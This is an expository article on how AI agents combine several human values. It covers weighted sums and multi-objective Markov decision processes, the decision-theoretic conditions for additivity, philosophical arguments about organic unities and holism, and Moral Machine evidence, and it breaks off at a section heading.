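# Non-linear and context-dependent value systems for AI agents

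## How an agent's values are usually combined

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, often on behalf of a person. Many agents have to serve several human values at once. A navigation system, for example, should choose a route that is quick and uses little fuel, but the quickest route is often not the most fuel-efficient. The agent therefore needs a rule for combining the values, usually a weighted sum. It scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by a fixed number representing that value's importance, and adds up the results.

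There are two main alternatives to combining an agent's values in a weighted sum. One replaces the sum with a non-linear function so that, for instance, good scores on one value cannot offset a disastrous score on another. The other keeps the sum but lets the weights, or the order of priority, change with the situation.

### Values, groundings and value systems

Words like "fairness" and "sustainability" are too vague for a program to act on. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) treat values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose exact meaning varies with context and over time. They saw this variation in their work on uHelp, an app for asking one's social network for everyday favours. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. This definition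 didn't suit a community that supported older people, because its older members mostly ask for help and rarely volunteer. This community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno also distinguish a value's meaning from its importance, since people can agree on what fairness is and still disagree about how much it matters.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formal model. In their model a value is just a label, such as "efficiency". A grounding is the function that measures how far each option serves each value in a given domain, so with two values it returns two numbers per option. A value system is an agent's ranking of the options, given those numbers. A utility function turns the numbers into a single one, and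 it represents a value system if the options the agent ranks higher always get the higher number. (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call it an aggregation function, and much of the technical literature calls it a scalarisation function.)

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a community roughly agrees on the grounding of a value in a given domain, such as what counts as sustainable driving, while each person has their own value system, which determines how much sustainability matters to them. They concede that this agreement may not exist in, say, a multicultural society.

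### Two routes

The running example is a car trip with two possible routes. Efficiency is the negative of travel time and sustainability is the negative of fuel consumption, so all scores are negative and higher is better. The route through the city centre is short but congested. The highway takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. One driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability, so the weights are 2 and 1.

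| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | 2 × (-1.8) + (-2.0) = -5.6 |
| Highway | -2.1 | -1.2 | 2 × (-2.1) + (-1.2) = -5.4 |

The highway has the higher total, even though the centre scores better on efficiency, which matters more to this driver. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which lowers its total by 0.6 after weighting, but it scores 0.8 higher on sustainability. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on a minor value compensates for a loss on a major one. Under a strict ranking of values, where sustainability could only break ties, the driver would have gone through the centre. For the centre to have the higher weighted total, efficiency would need more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability.

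Whether efficiency is "twice as important" depends on the measuring scales as well as the driver. Suppose someone converts the time scores from hours to minutes. The efficiency scores become -108 and -126, and the weighted totals become -218 for the centre and -253.2 for the highway. The centre now wins easily, although neither the roads nor the driver has changed. Reducing the weight on efficiency from 2 to one thirtieth would restore the old ranking.

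A weight is a kind of exchange rate. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weight on each mineral is its price per kilo. A price of 40 means nothing without a unit such as "per kilo" or "per tonne", and a weight of 2 also needs a unit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this and prove which changes of scale are harmless. Adding a constant to all the scores on one value never affects a weighted ranking, and neither does multiplying the scores on every value by the same positive factor. Converting hours to minutes multiplies the scores on only one value, which is why it reversed the choice.

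Researchers often rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 rank options the same way as weights of 2 and 1. The rescaled weights look like percentages of importance, but they still depend on the units used to measure each value.

### A trip as a sequence of decisions

A car chooses its route one junction at a time, not from a list of whole routes as we have assumed so far. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. In the road example, a state is the stretch of road the car is on, and an action is the choice of the next stretch at the coming junction. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The next state is certain on a road map, but it may be uncertain in other problems. For example, an action that breaks a rule can lead to one state if somebody detects and punishes the violation,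 and to another if nobody does. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, which here is a complete trip. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, each step yields one number, the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The only difference in a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is that each step yields a reward vector, a list with one number for each value.

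Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built such a model from part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. They assigned penalties for fuel, discomfort and time by type of road. In that order, each unit of length yields the reward vector (-12, -30, -14.29) on a primary road and (-20, -1, -66.67) on a residential street. The residential street is worse for fuel and much worse for time, but far more comfortable, because the model treats fast roads as uncomfortable. Before applying any weights, they divided each kind of penalty by the penalty of the most heavily penalized path, to bring the three scales close together.

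Three assumptions connect these step-by-step rewards to a value system:

1. Alignment adds up over steps. How well a trip serves sustainability is the sum of how well each stretch of road serves it.
2. A value system is a positive weighted sum of those totals. An agent may be indifferent to a value and give it a weight of zero, but no agent wants to make things worse on any value.
3. Agents choose rationally by their value systems. They look for the trajectory with the highest weighted total, and anything else they care about can only settle ties.

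None of these is obviously true of people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the second one strict because it limits which value systems an agent can have. On the third, they acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people make moral judgements mostly by quick intuition rather than deliberate calculation. They reply that the model only has to reproduce what people choose, not how they arrive at it. It is reasonable to hope that it can, but this is still a hypothesis, and they present it as one. Their experiments use simulated agents built to choose by weighted sums, so they can show whether an algorithm recovers those weights but not whether human drivers have such weights.

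### Why the weighted sum is popular

The main attraction is mathematical. Suppose the highway trip consists of two stretches, a slip road with the reward vector (-0.6, -0.5) and the highway proper with (-1.5, -0.7). One way to evaluate the trip is to add the vectors first, which gives (-2.1, -1.2), and then apply the weights of 2 and 1, which gives -5.4. The other way is to weigh each stretch as the car drives it. The slip road comes to -1.7 and the highway proper to -3.7, and the sum is again -5.4. This works for any trip and any fixed weights, because multiplication distributes over addition. Writing $\mathbf{w}$ for the list of weights and $\mathbf{r}_t$ for the reward vector at step $t$:

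$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_t \mathbf{r}_t \;=\; \sum_t \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t$$

The right-hand side is a sum of single numbers, so the designer can replace each reward vector with its weighted sum at the outset and get an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward. Roijers and colleagues show that the equality also holds when outcomes are uncertain and the agent maximises an average, and when later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

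Most standard methods for planning and learning depend on rewards that add up. They use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward from the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows. If the total value is not the sum of the rewards from each step, the equation no longer applies. Additive rewards also guarantee that an ordinary decision process that runs indefinitely with discounted rewards has a best policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomness. For example, a car with fixed weights doesn't have to keep track of how much fuel it has burned, because the best way to continue from a given junction is the same whatever happened before. Non-linear utility functions generally lack this property.

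Some researchers go further and doubt that multi-objective models are needed. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Roijers and colleagues point out that reducing several objectives to one requires choosing a utility function and then finding a single reward whose sum over time matches it. When the weights are known and fixed, the second step takes no extra work, and the hypothesis looks right for that case.

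The vector is still useful, mostly because the weights may differ between people or may not be known in advance. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that must trade commuters' time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planning again every morning may be too slow, so the operator can instead compute a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, and look up the right one each day. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) similarly use one reward vector for a whole society and separate weights for each group within it.

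The second attraction is that people can read the weights. In the paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated a firefighter with two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives ahead of almost everything else. Containing a fire scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 on proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire gets worse. The researchers moved the weight from proximity to professionalism in steps of 0.2 and averaged the results over 1,000 sampled trajectories for each setting. With each step, average professionalism rose, from 4.26 to 4.89 overall, and average proximity fell, from 3.51 to 2.91. An operator who wants a more cautious firefighter therefore knows which weight to raise and roughly how much proximity will fall.

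This legibility is limited, however, because more than one set of weights can correctly describe the same behaviour. On the Shanghai roads, fuel consumption and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so noticeably different weights on sustainability and efficiency can produce the same routes.

### Where a fixed sum runs out

An agent with fixed weights can still respond to circumstances, because the grounding can depend on the state. In the firefighter simulation, for example, ordering an evacuation when nobody is left to evacuate scores -1 on both values. But the rate at which the agent trades one value for another stays the same in every state. A driver who would accept three extra minutes to save a given amount of fuel on an empty road must accept the same trade in a crowded neighbourhood.

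Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a positive weighted sum will fit in many cases but need not fit in all of them, and that it has a limited ability to represent more complex preferences. They suggest that another neural network could serve as a more flexible utility function, but warn that it would "seriously harm the interpretability" of the model. Interpretability is one of the two reasons for using a weighted sum.

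To get around this, they propose keeping the sum but letting its weights depend on conditions that a person can read, perhaps as rules or a decision tree. On the Shanghai roads, for example, an agent might generally favour efficiency but switch to a value system that favours sustainability when it enters a densely populated area.

To see the benefit of this change, suppose a driver faces the same two-route scores twice, once in open country and once in a dense district. With weights of 3 and 1 in open country, the first route totals -7.4 and the second -7.5, so the driver takes the faster one. With weights of 1 and 3 in the dense district, the totals are -7.8 and -5.7, so the driver takes the cleaner one. No single pair of weights can produce both choices, because the scores are the same each time and both preferences are strict. Each of the two rules is still as easy to read as the original.

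This is a proposal, not a result. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether an agent could learn such switching value systems efficiently from observed behaviour, and whether it could identify the boundaries between contexts by itself. The group's earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), lists adaptation to varying contexts as future work. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) then gave a short formal version in which the weights are a function of context. It covers single choices, such as picking a whole route for a leisure trip or a business trip, and leaves sequences of decisions for later work.

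## What must be true of values for a weighted sum to fit them

A weighted sum can represent a person's value system only if that person's preferences meet certain conditions. Economists and decision theorists worked out these conditions mostly between the 1950s and the 1970s, with decisions about purchases, airports and medical treatments in mind. Some conditions guarantee only that the options can be ranked by assigning each one a number. Further conditions allow that number to be a sum with one term for each value, and stricter ones allow each term to be a fixed weight times a score.

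### When a number can rank the options

*Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) sets out two requirements for any utility function. Preferences must be transitive, so that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. They must also be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. If someone finds two values incomparable, and so cannot rank certain options at all, no utility function of any shape can represent their preferences, because a utility function assigns each option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

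A strict priority between values is complete and transitive, but sometimes no utility function can represent it. Suppose efficiency and sustainability both vary continuously, and sustainability matters only when options tie on efficiency. Each level of efficiency then needs its own interval of numbers for ranking levels of sustainability, and the number line can't contain that many non-overlapping intervals. This problem doesn't arise with a finite list of options. In the two-route example, any weight ratio above 2.67 gives the same choice as a strict priority for efficiency.

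### Independence between values

A utility function is additive if it has one term for each value and each term depends only on the score for that value:

$$u(x_1,\dots,x_n)=u_1(x_1)+\dots+u_n(x_n)$$

The terms can have any shape here. A weighted sum is the special case in which each term is $w_i x_i$.

Additive functions depend on a condition called preferential independence. In *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, Keeney (1976) calls a set of values preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of outcomes that differ only within the set stays the same whatever levels the other values are fixed at. If this is true of every set of values, the independence is mutual.

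A driver might care about time, fuel and comfort. On a smooth highway she would accept ten extra minutes to save a litre of fuel. On a bumpy back road she would accept only two, because she wants the bumps to end. Her trade-off between time and fuel depends on comfort, so no additive function represents her preferences.

Other things being equal, this driver always prefers a shorter trip, a more economical one and a smoother one. These preferences show only that each value, taken singly, is independent of the others. Any function that rises with every score has this property, including functions that are nothing like a sum. With three or more values, the informative test is whether the trade-off between two of them changes with the level of a third.

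The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with three or more values, mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive function, given some background conditions. In the version Abdellaoui and Gonzales present, each value must matter to some choice, the scales must be fine enough for a change on one value to match a change on another exactly, and no value may be infinitely more important than another. The theorem also assumes that the person can rank every combination of scores, including those that never occur. In the Shanghai road model, for example, fast roads are always uncomfortable, but the theorem applies only if the driver also has preferences about fast, comfortable ones.

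A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman reduces the number of sets of values that must be checked. As Keeney reports it, if two overlapping sets are each preferentially independent of the remaining values, then so are their union, their intersection and the parts in which they differ. With time, fuel and comfort, it is enough to check two pairs, time with fuel and fuel with comfort. The preferential independence of the third pair and of each single value then follows.

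With only two values, there is no third value that could affect the trade-off between them, so the independence condition rules out very little, and Abdellaoui and Gonzales add the Thomsen condition. Let $(a,q)$ be an outcome that scores $a$ on the first value and $q$ on the second. If a person is indifferent between $(a,q)$ and $(b,r)$, and also between $(b,p)$ and $(c,q)$, the person must be indifferent between $(a,p)$ and $(c,r)$. Any additive function satisfies this condition, because adding the equations for the first two indifferences cancels the terms for $b$ and $q$.

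When an additive function exists, it is unique except that one can multiply all its terms by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each. These are the same changes of scale that leave a weighted ranking intact.

### From a sum to a weighted sum

A weighted sum also needs constant marginal value, meaning that each extra unit of a value must be worth as much as the one before. Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe a procedure for constructing the terms of an additive function, which can also test this condition. Suppose the analyst asks a driver how short a trip using 4 litres of fuel would have to be to match a 60-minute trip using 3 litres, and she answers 50 minutes. The analyst then repeats the question with a 50-minute trip using 3 litres, and continues from each new answer. Every answer compensates her for the same extra litre, so every reduction in time is worth the same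 to her. If the reductions differ in length, the marginal value of time is not constant for her.

If she answers 50, 40 and 30 minutes, each minute saved is worth the same to her. If she answers 50, 38 and 22, each further minute saved is worth less. An additive function can still represent her preferences in the second case, but not one that gives minutes a fixed weight.

One remedy is to measure efficiency by its worth to the driver instead of in minutes, which makes the additive function a weighted sum again. This works for a single choice between whole trips, but it can clash with the assumption that alignment adds up over steps. Suppose the harm from a bumpy road grows with the square of the minutes spent on it. Two minutes do 4 units of harm, but an agent that scores each minute separately and adds the results counts only 1 + 1 = 2. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective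 Reinforcement Learning*, therefore stress that an agent must apply a non-linear utility function to its accumulated totals, not to the reward at each step.

### Independence under risk

Choices between certain outcomes don't always show whether a utility function is a product or a sum. Doctors and health economists often measure a treatment by multiplying the quality of life it brings by the number of years it lasts. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of quality and years, and taking logarithms never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. So as long as quality is above zero and outcomes are certain, a patient who maximises the product makes the same choices as one who maximises the sum of the logarithms.

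The two patients have different preferences under risk. Suppose quality is either 1 or 0.25 and the treatment lasts either 40 years or 10. The best outcome has a product of 40, the worst has a product of 2.5, and both mixed outcomes have a product of 10. An even chance of the best or worst outcome gives an average product of 21.25, while an even chance of either mixed outcome gives an average of 10. The patient who maximises the average product therefore strongly prefers the first gamble. The patient who maximises the average of the summed logarithms is indifferent, because the logarithms of 40 and 2.5 have the same sum as two logarithms of 10.

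This comparison is the standard test for additivity under risk, and it works for any two values. One lottery gives even odds of the best score on both values or the worst score on both. The other gives even odds of the two mixed outcomes, best on the first value and worst on the second, or the reverse. Each value has a 50% chance of its best score in both lotteries, so the only difference is whether the good scores come together. An additive function gives both lotteries the same average, namely half the sum of all four terms:

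$$\tfrac12\left[u_1(\text{best})+u_1(\text{worst})+u_2(\text{best})+u_2(\text{worst})\right]$$

Anyone who prefers one of the lotteries therefore has no additive utility function under risk. In *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions* (1965), Fishburn defined independence as indifference between even-odds gambles of this kind. A 1976 textbook by Keeney and Howard Raiffa called this condition additive independence and made it a standard part of decision analysis. Fishburn also remarked, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), that most procedures for rating people and products by several criteria rely on independence, often implicitly.

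"Independence" is also the name of an axiom of expected utility theory, which is easy to confuse with independence between attributes. The axiom is about gambles. If a person prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of C should not change the preference. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, treat the two kinds of independence as separate ideas with related histories. An agent can obey the axiom and still prefer one of the two lotteries.

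### A product term for people who fail the test

Someone who fails the lottery test may still have fairly simple preferences. One value is utility independent of another if the person's ranking of gambles on the first does not depend on the level at which the second is fixed. An analyst could check this by asking a driver what certain travel time she would accept in place of an even chance of 20 or 60 minutes, with fuel use fixed at 2 litres, then 4, then 6. If her answer is the same each time, efficiency is utility independent of sustainability. Keeney notes that utility independence implies preferential independence, since a certain outcome is a gamble with one possible result, but that the reverse does not hold.

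If each of two values is utility independent of the other, the utility function has this form:

$$u(x_1,x_2)=k_1u_1(x_1)+k_2u_2(x_2)+k\,k_1k_2\,u_1(x_1)\,u_2(x_2)$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ run from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive, and $k_1+k_2+k\,k_1k_2=1$, so that the best outcome is worth 1. The last term rewards or penalises the combination. Three sets of numbers show its effect on the lottery test:

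| $k_1$ and $k_2$ | Coefficient of the product, $k\,k_1k_2$ | Average, best on both or worst on both | Average, one mixed outcome or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | -0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the coefficient is negative, the values are substitutes. A good score on either one achieves most of what the person wants, so the person chooses the mixed lottery, which guarantees one good score. If the coefficient is positive, the values are complements, and a good score on one is worth little without a good score on the other. If it is zero, the function is additive. Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that if the values are mutually utility independent and the two levels of each value differ in worth, indifference in a single test of this kind implies that the coefficient is zero.

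The product term makes sense only over a limited range. Without the scaling constants, the function is $u_1+u_2+k\,u_1u_2$, so an extra unit of $u_1$ adds $1+k\,u_2$. If $u_2$ can go far enough up or down, this amount becomes negative, and the person wants less of the first value. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) proves a similar general result. Under its independence assumptions, if utility has no upper or lower limit, either preferences over some attributes reverse or the function must be additive.

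Such a reversal is not always a mistake. Some patients judge a state of health to be worse than death, so its quality is negative for them and more years in it make the outcome worse.

### Moral cases

Diminishing returns are the mildest problem for a weighted sum. The first thousand pounds of aid to a poor family does more good than the tenth thousand. This violates only the condition of constant marginal value, so an additive function can still fit if its term for aid is curved.

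A minimum that no gain can offset is harder to fit. Suppose a delivery robot must never let pedestrian safety fall below a certain level, however much time it would save. A weighted sum cannot express this, because it gives every unit of safety the same weight, including the one that crosses the minimum. An additive function can, if it subtracts 1,000 for falling below the minimum and time savings are never worth more than 10. But if the value of time savings has no upper limit, a large enough saving outweighs any finite penalty.

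Even when the savings are limited, a finite penalty allows some risk of falling below the minimum. With a penalty of 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below it lowers the expected total by 1 unit, so a time saving worth 2 units justifies the risk. Some people will find that acceptable, since every delivery carries some risk. But if someone thinks no saving can justify any increase in that probability, however small, no utility function's expected value can represent their preferences.

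A different kind of minimum protects whichever value is doing worst. An agent might do this by giving the most weight to its lowest score. The trade-off between two values then depends on whether a third is lower than both, so preferential independence fails. The rule also requires more information than a sum does. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) explains that an additive model only requires comparing units across values, while a model that depends on the ranking of the scores requires comparing their levels. For a car buyer, that means deciding whether a car's colour is better or worse than its fuel consumption.

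Values that matter only together, such as quality and length of life, fail the lottery test. If one of them can be zero, they also fail preferential independence. For example, a patient is indifferent between living ten years and forty if their quality of life is zero, but not if it is positive.

In the last case, a consideration counts for an act in one situation and against it in another. The pleasure a joke gives people usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure a torturer takes in his work makes it worse. With everything else fixed, outcomes with more pleasure rank higher in the first situation and lower in the second. This violates even the weak requirement that each single value be independent of the rest, and no rescaling of pleasure can fix it.

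### Moore, Kagan and Dancy

Philosophers have argued about the last two cases for over a century, largely without reference to decision theory. They ask whether value or moral status is additive. *The Significance of Value Additivity* uses "additive" to mean that a whole is worth exactly the sum of what its parts are worth separately.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that we cannot assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, and so does bare awareness, but that a person's awareness of a beautiful object has great value. He called wholes that are worth more than the sum of their parts organic unities. In his view, the parts keep the value they had alone, and the whole has some further value of its own. This resembles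 the function with a product term, which adds a third contribution for the combination to the two separate ones.

One reply is that Moore left out a part of the whole, namely the relation between the object and the awareness of it. If that relation is itself valuable, including it may make the sum correct. *The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions other examples of organic unities, such as a team of mediocre players who coordinate well and defeat a team of brilliant individualists, and a knife and fork that are much more useful together than apart. These examples concern usefulness, so they don't by themselves show that things good for their own sake combine in the same way. The distinction matters less for an AI agent, because its designers have to get the ranking right whether the values are ends or means.

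Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a common way of arguing in ethics, which compares two cases that differ in one factor. James Rachels had used such a pair. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown and does nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself, it makes a moral difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike.
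2. It makes no difference in this pair, since the two men behave equally badly.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

Kagan rejected the first premise. It would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum of separate contributions, because the same term would then appear in every total. But factors may interact. Many people think that killing is normally worse than letting die, but that in self-defence, killing an attacker is just as permissible as letting him die. Self-defence then seems to cancel the difference between the two acts, as multiplying by zero would, instead of outweighing it.

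A defender of addition can answer that one permissible act can be worse than another. If self-defence contributes 100, killing -50 and letting die -20, then killing the attacker in self-defence totals 50 and letting the attacker die totals 80. Both acts are permissible, and the killing is somewhat worse. This answer is consistent, but it requires people to agree that the killing is worse, and some will see no difference.

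*A dilemma for reasons additivity* (2021) gives another argument against the additive model. In some cases a person ought to do something if at least one of two factors is present, and in others only if both are. The paper argues that morality contains both kinds of case but the additive model can accommodate only one or the other. If the opposing reasons have a weight of 5, two factors that weigh 6 each are sufficient separately, while two that weigh 3 each are sufficient only together. No pair of fixed weights does both, so the model can't fit both kinds of case when they involve the same factors and opposing reasons. If the factors differ, a defender of the model can try giving them different weights.

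Jonathan Dancy goes further than Moore. He argues that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. He starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy argues that moral reasons work the same way. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. He concludes that morality does not depend on general principles that assign each feature a fixed role.

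Some critics say that Dancy describes the reasons incompletely. In their view, the full reason is that I borrowed the book from someone entitled to it, and that reason always counts in favour of returning it. Others accept the examples but deny that we must give up principles, because a principle can include its own conditions, for instance "pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering". Both replies seem sound, but neither helps a weighted sum of the original values, because the first replaces those values with more specific ones and the second makes their contribution conditional.

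Kagan's discussion leaves two ways to accommodate interactions between factors. The first is to combine their contributions with a function other than addition, which corresponds to giving an AI agent a non-linear utility function. The second is to keep adding the contributions but let each factor's weight, or whether it counts for or against, depend on the other factors, which corresponds to a contextual value system. The second is compatible with holism, because the agent can use the context to set the weights before adding.

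### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 proved a theorem about combining the preferences of several people. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society, or an impartial observer, also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

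It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. This is striking because the premises don't involve addition. If values could take the place of persons, the result would seem to show that any rational agent combines its values by a weighted sum.

One problem with substituting values for people in Harsanyi's theorem is that his individual utilities come from people's preferences between lotteries. A value such as sustainability has a grounding that scores outcomes but doesn't specify an attitude to risk. Somebody has to stipulate that a gamble serves sustainability exactly as well as a guaranteed outcome whose score equals the gamble's average.

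The third premise is also a problem. Applied to values, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever they are equally good on each value taken separately. The two lotteries in the test for additive independence meet this condition because they give each value the same chances, so someone who prefers one of them will reject the premise. The premise has an independent justification when it is applied to persons, since nobody has a complaint if nobody minds which lottery society chooses. That justification doesn't carry over to values, because one person may live with all the consequences and care a great deal whether the good scores come together. Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a single person's values fit a weighted sum, unless that person is already indifferent between such lotteries.

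Harsanyi's premise is controversial even when applied to people, because it rules out a preference for equal outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues describe a welfare function that sorts people's utilities and gives the most weight to the lowest. With a weight of 2 for the worse-off person and 1 for the better-off, an outcome of 5 for each scores 15, and an outcome of 10 for one and 0 for the other scores 10. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gets the 10 also scores 10 on average. Each person expects 5 from either the coin toss or the equal outcome, so society would be indifferent between them under Harsanyi's premise, but the function scores the equal outcome higher.

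Vamplew and colleagues also distinguish combining values from combining different people's utilities. In their most general scheme, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over the values, and a second function combines the stakeholders' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem, if one accepts its premises, applies to the second function but does not restrict the shape of the first.

### Making the values more specific

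One can always restore a weighted sum by redefining the values. If the quality and length of life matter only in combination, one can add a third value, "years of good health", whose score is the product of the other two. The function with a product term is then a weighted sum of three values. Likewise, one can split pleasure into innocent pleasure and cruel pleasure, and give the second no positive weight.

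Splitting pleasure in two is often an improvement, because it expresses what people had in mind all along. But the method becomes unwieldy when applied systematically. Abdellaoui and Gonzales give a general form for three values that has seven terms: three for single values, three for pairs and one for all three together. Ten values would need up to 1,023 terms. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent built on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten objectives before any combinations. They add that most existing multi-objective learning algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most studies use two to four. Keeney and Raiffa had a similar worry about people, and for four or more attributes they advised analysts to consider only the additive form and the form with a single interaction constant.

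The weights also become harder to interpret. We can read a weight on travel time as the amount of fuel a driver would use to save a minute. A weight on "years of good health" has no such meaning, because nobody can change that score while holding both quality and length of life fixed. A community also has to agree on a grounding for each new value. At the extreme, a designer could define one value called "overall goodness" and give it a weight of 1. The weighted sum would always fit, but it would not show how the original values combine.

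### One number or a linear function

AI researchers have recently disputed the same issue. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence in all its forms. They accepted that agents have many goals, but held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They preferred this general problem to specialised ones because solving it would also solve them.

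Vamplew and co-authors replied in 2022 that reward vectors are more general than single rewards, the opposite of what Silver's side had claimed. A single reward is a vector with only one entry, so an agent built for vectors can also handle single rewards, but not the reverse. They also argued that a weighted combination restricts which behaviour the agent can find, that one number cannot represent a lexicographic ordering, and that an agent trained on a combined reward learns about only one set of priorities.

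The first of these objections applies only to linear functions, and a single number need not be linear in the values. A designer can give one reward at the end of a trip and set it equal to any function of the totals, linear or not. The agent may then have to track its running totals to act well, but the reward is still one number. The objection about lexicographic orderings applies to any single number, but only when the outcomes vary continuously or when the agent must not accept even a tiny probability of loss on the higher value in exchange for a gain on the lower one.

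Silver and his colleagues' claim about what a reward can represent therefore holds for many more value systems than a weighted sum could fit. A number that ranks the options exists under fairly weak conditions, but it is a linear function of the values only under much stronger ones. The moral cases above give good reasons to doubt that people's values always meet these stronger conditions.

The objection about priorities is the most practical of the three, and it applies even if a weighted sum perfectly fits the values of the agent's owner. When priorities change, an agent that learned only from a combined reward has to learn again, while one that kept the values separate can switch to a policy prepared in advance, like the transport operator facing a new pollution price.

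## How people trade values off in different situations

Researchers can test whether people combine values additively and whether the weights they give those values stay fixed. Much of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices about who should live or die. These choices create sharp conflicts between values, but the results may not carry over to everyday trade-offs, such as between saving time and saving fuel.

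### Whom should the car hit?

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected roughly forty million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They started with an additive model, which gives each type of pedestrian, such as a girl, a male doctor or a dog, a fixed worth and adds up the worth of everyone in a group. It then subtracts one penalty if the car has to swerve to save the group, and another if the group is crossing illegally. The model predicts that the further one group's total exceeds the other's, the more likely people are to save it.

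The model correctly predicted 75.6% of decisions on dilemmas that were not used to fit it. A neural network that could combine the same information in any way, not just additively, predicted 76.8%, only 1.2 percentage points more. Because people disagree, even guessing the majority's answer to each dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time.

Although the average gain is small, the additive model made large errors in particular cases. In one of the worst, it predicted that 70% of people would choose an option that only 30% chose. The worst errors came from dilemmas in which the car could either kill a person crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing often added up to more than the difference in worth between the person and the animal, so the model predicted that people would save the animal, but most people saved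 the person.

Agrawal and colleagues corrected this with an extra term that favours humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. They kept adding such terms, including combinations of two or three conditions, until the model matched the neural network's accuracy. They also tried adding every two-way and three-way combination of the original features and using an algorithm to discard the unreliable ones, but that raised accuracy only to about 76%.

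One comparison tests additivity directly. Suppose a car must hit either a boy or an old man, and in a second version the same extra man joins each side. In an additive model, the extra man cancels out. When the boy's side was in the car's path and crossing legally, people saved that side 88% of the time with or without the extra man. When it was crossing illegally, they saved the boy 64% of the time if he was alone, but only 52% of the time if the man was with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the rule but not an adult who should know better. They registered their predictions before running a follow-up experiment. Three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and they found no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted none. However, the percentages in their table run in the opposite direction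 to their text, perhaps because two column headings are swapped.

The dataset also pools choices from millions of people, which can make strict rules look like smooth trade-offs. If half the participants always saved the younger group and half always saved the larger one, the pooled choices would look like a trade-off between age and group size that no participant had made.

### Compromises in war

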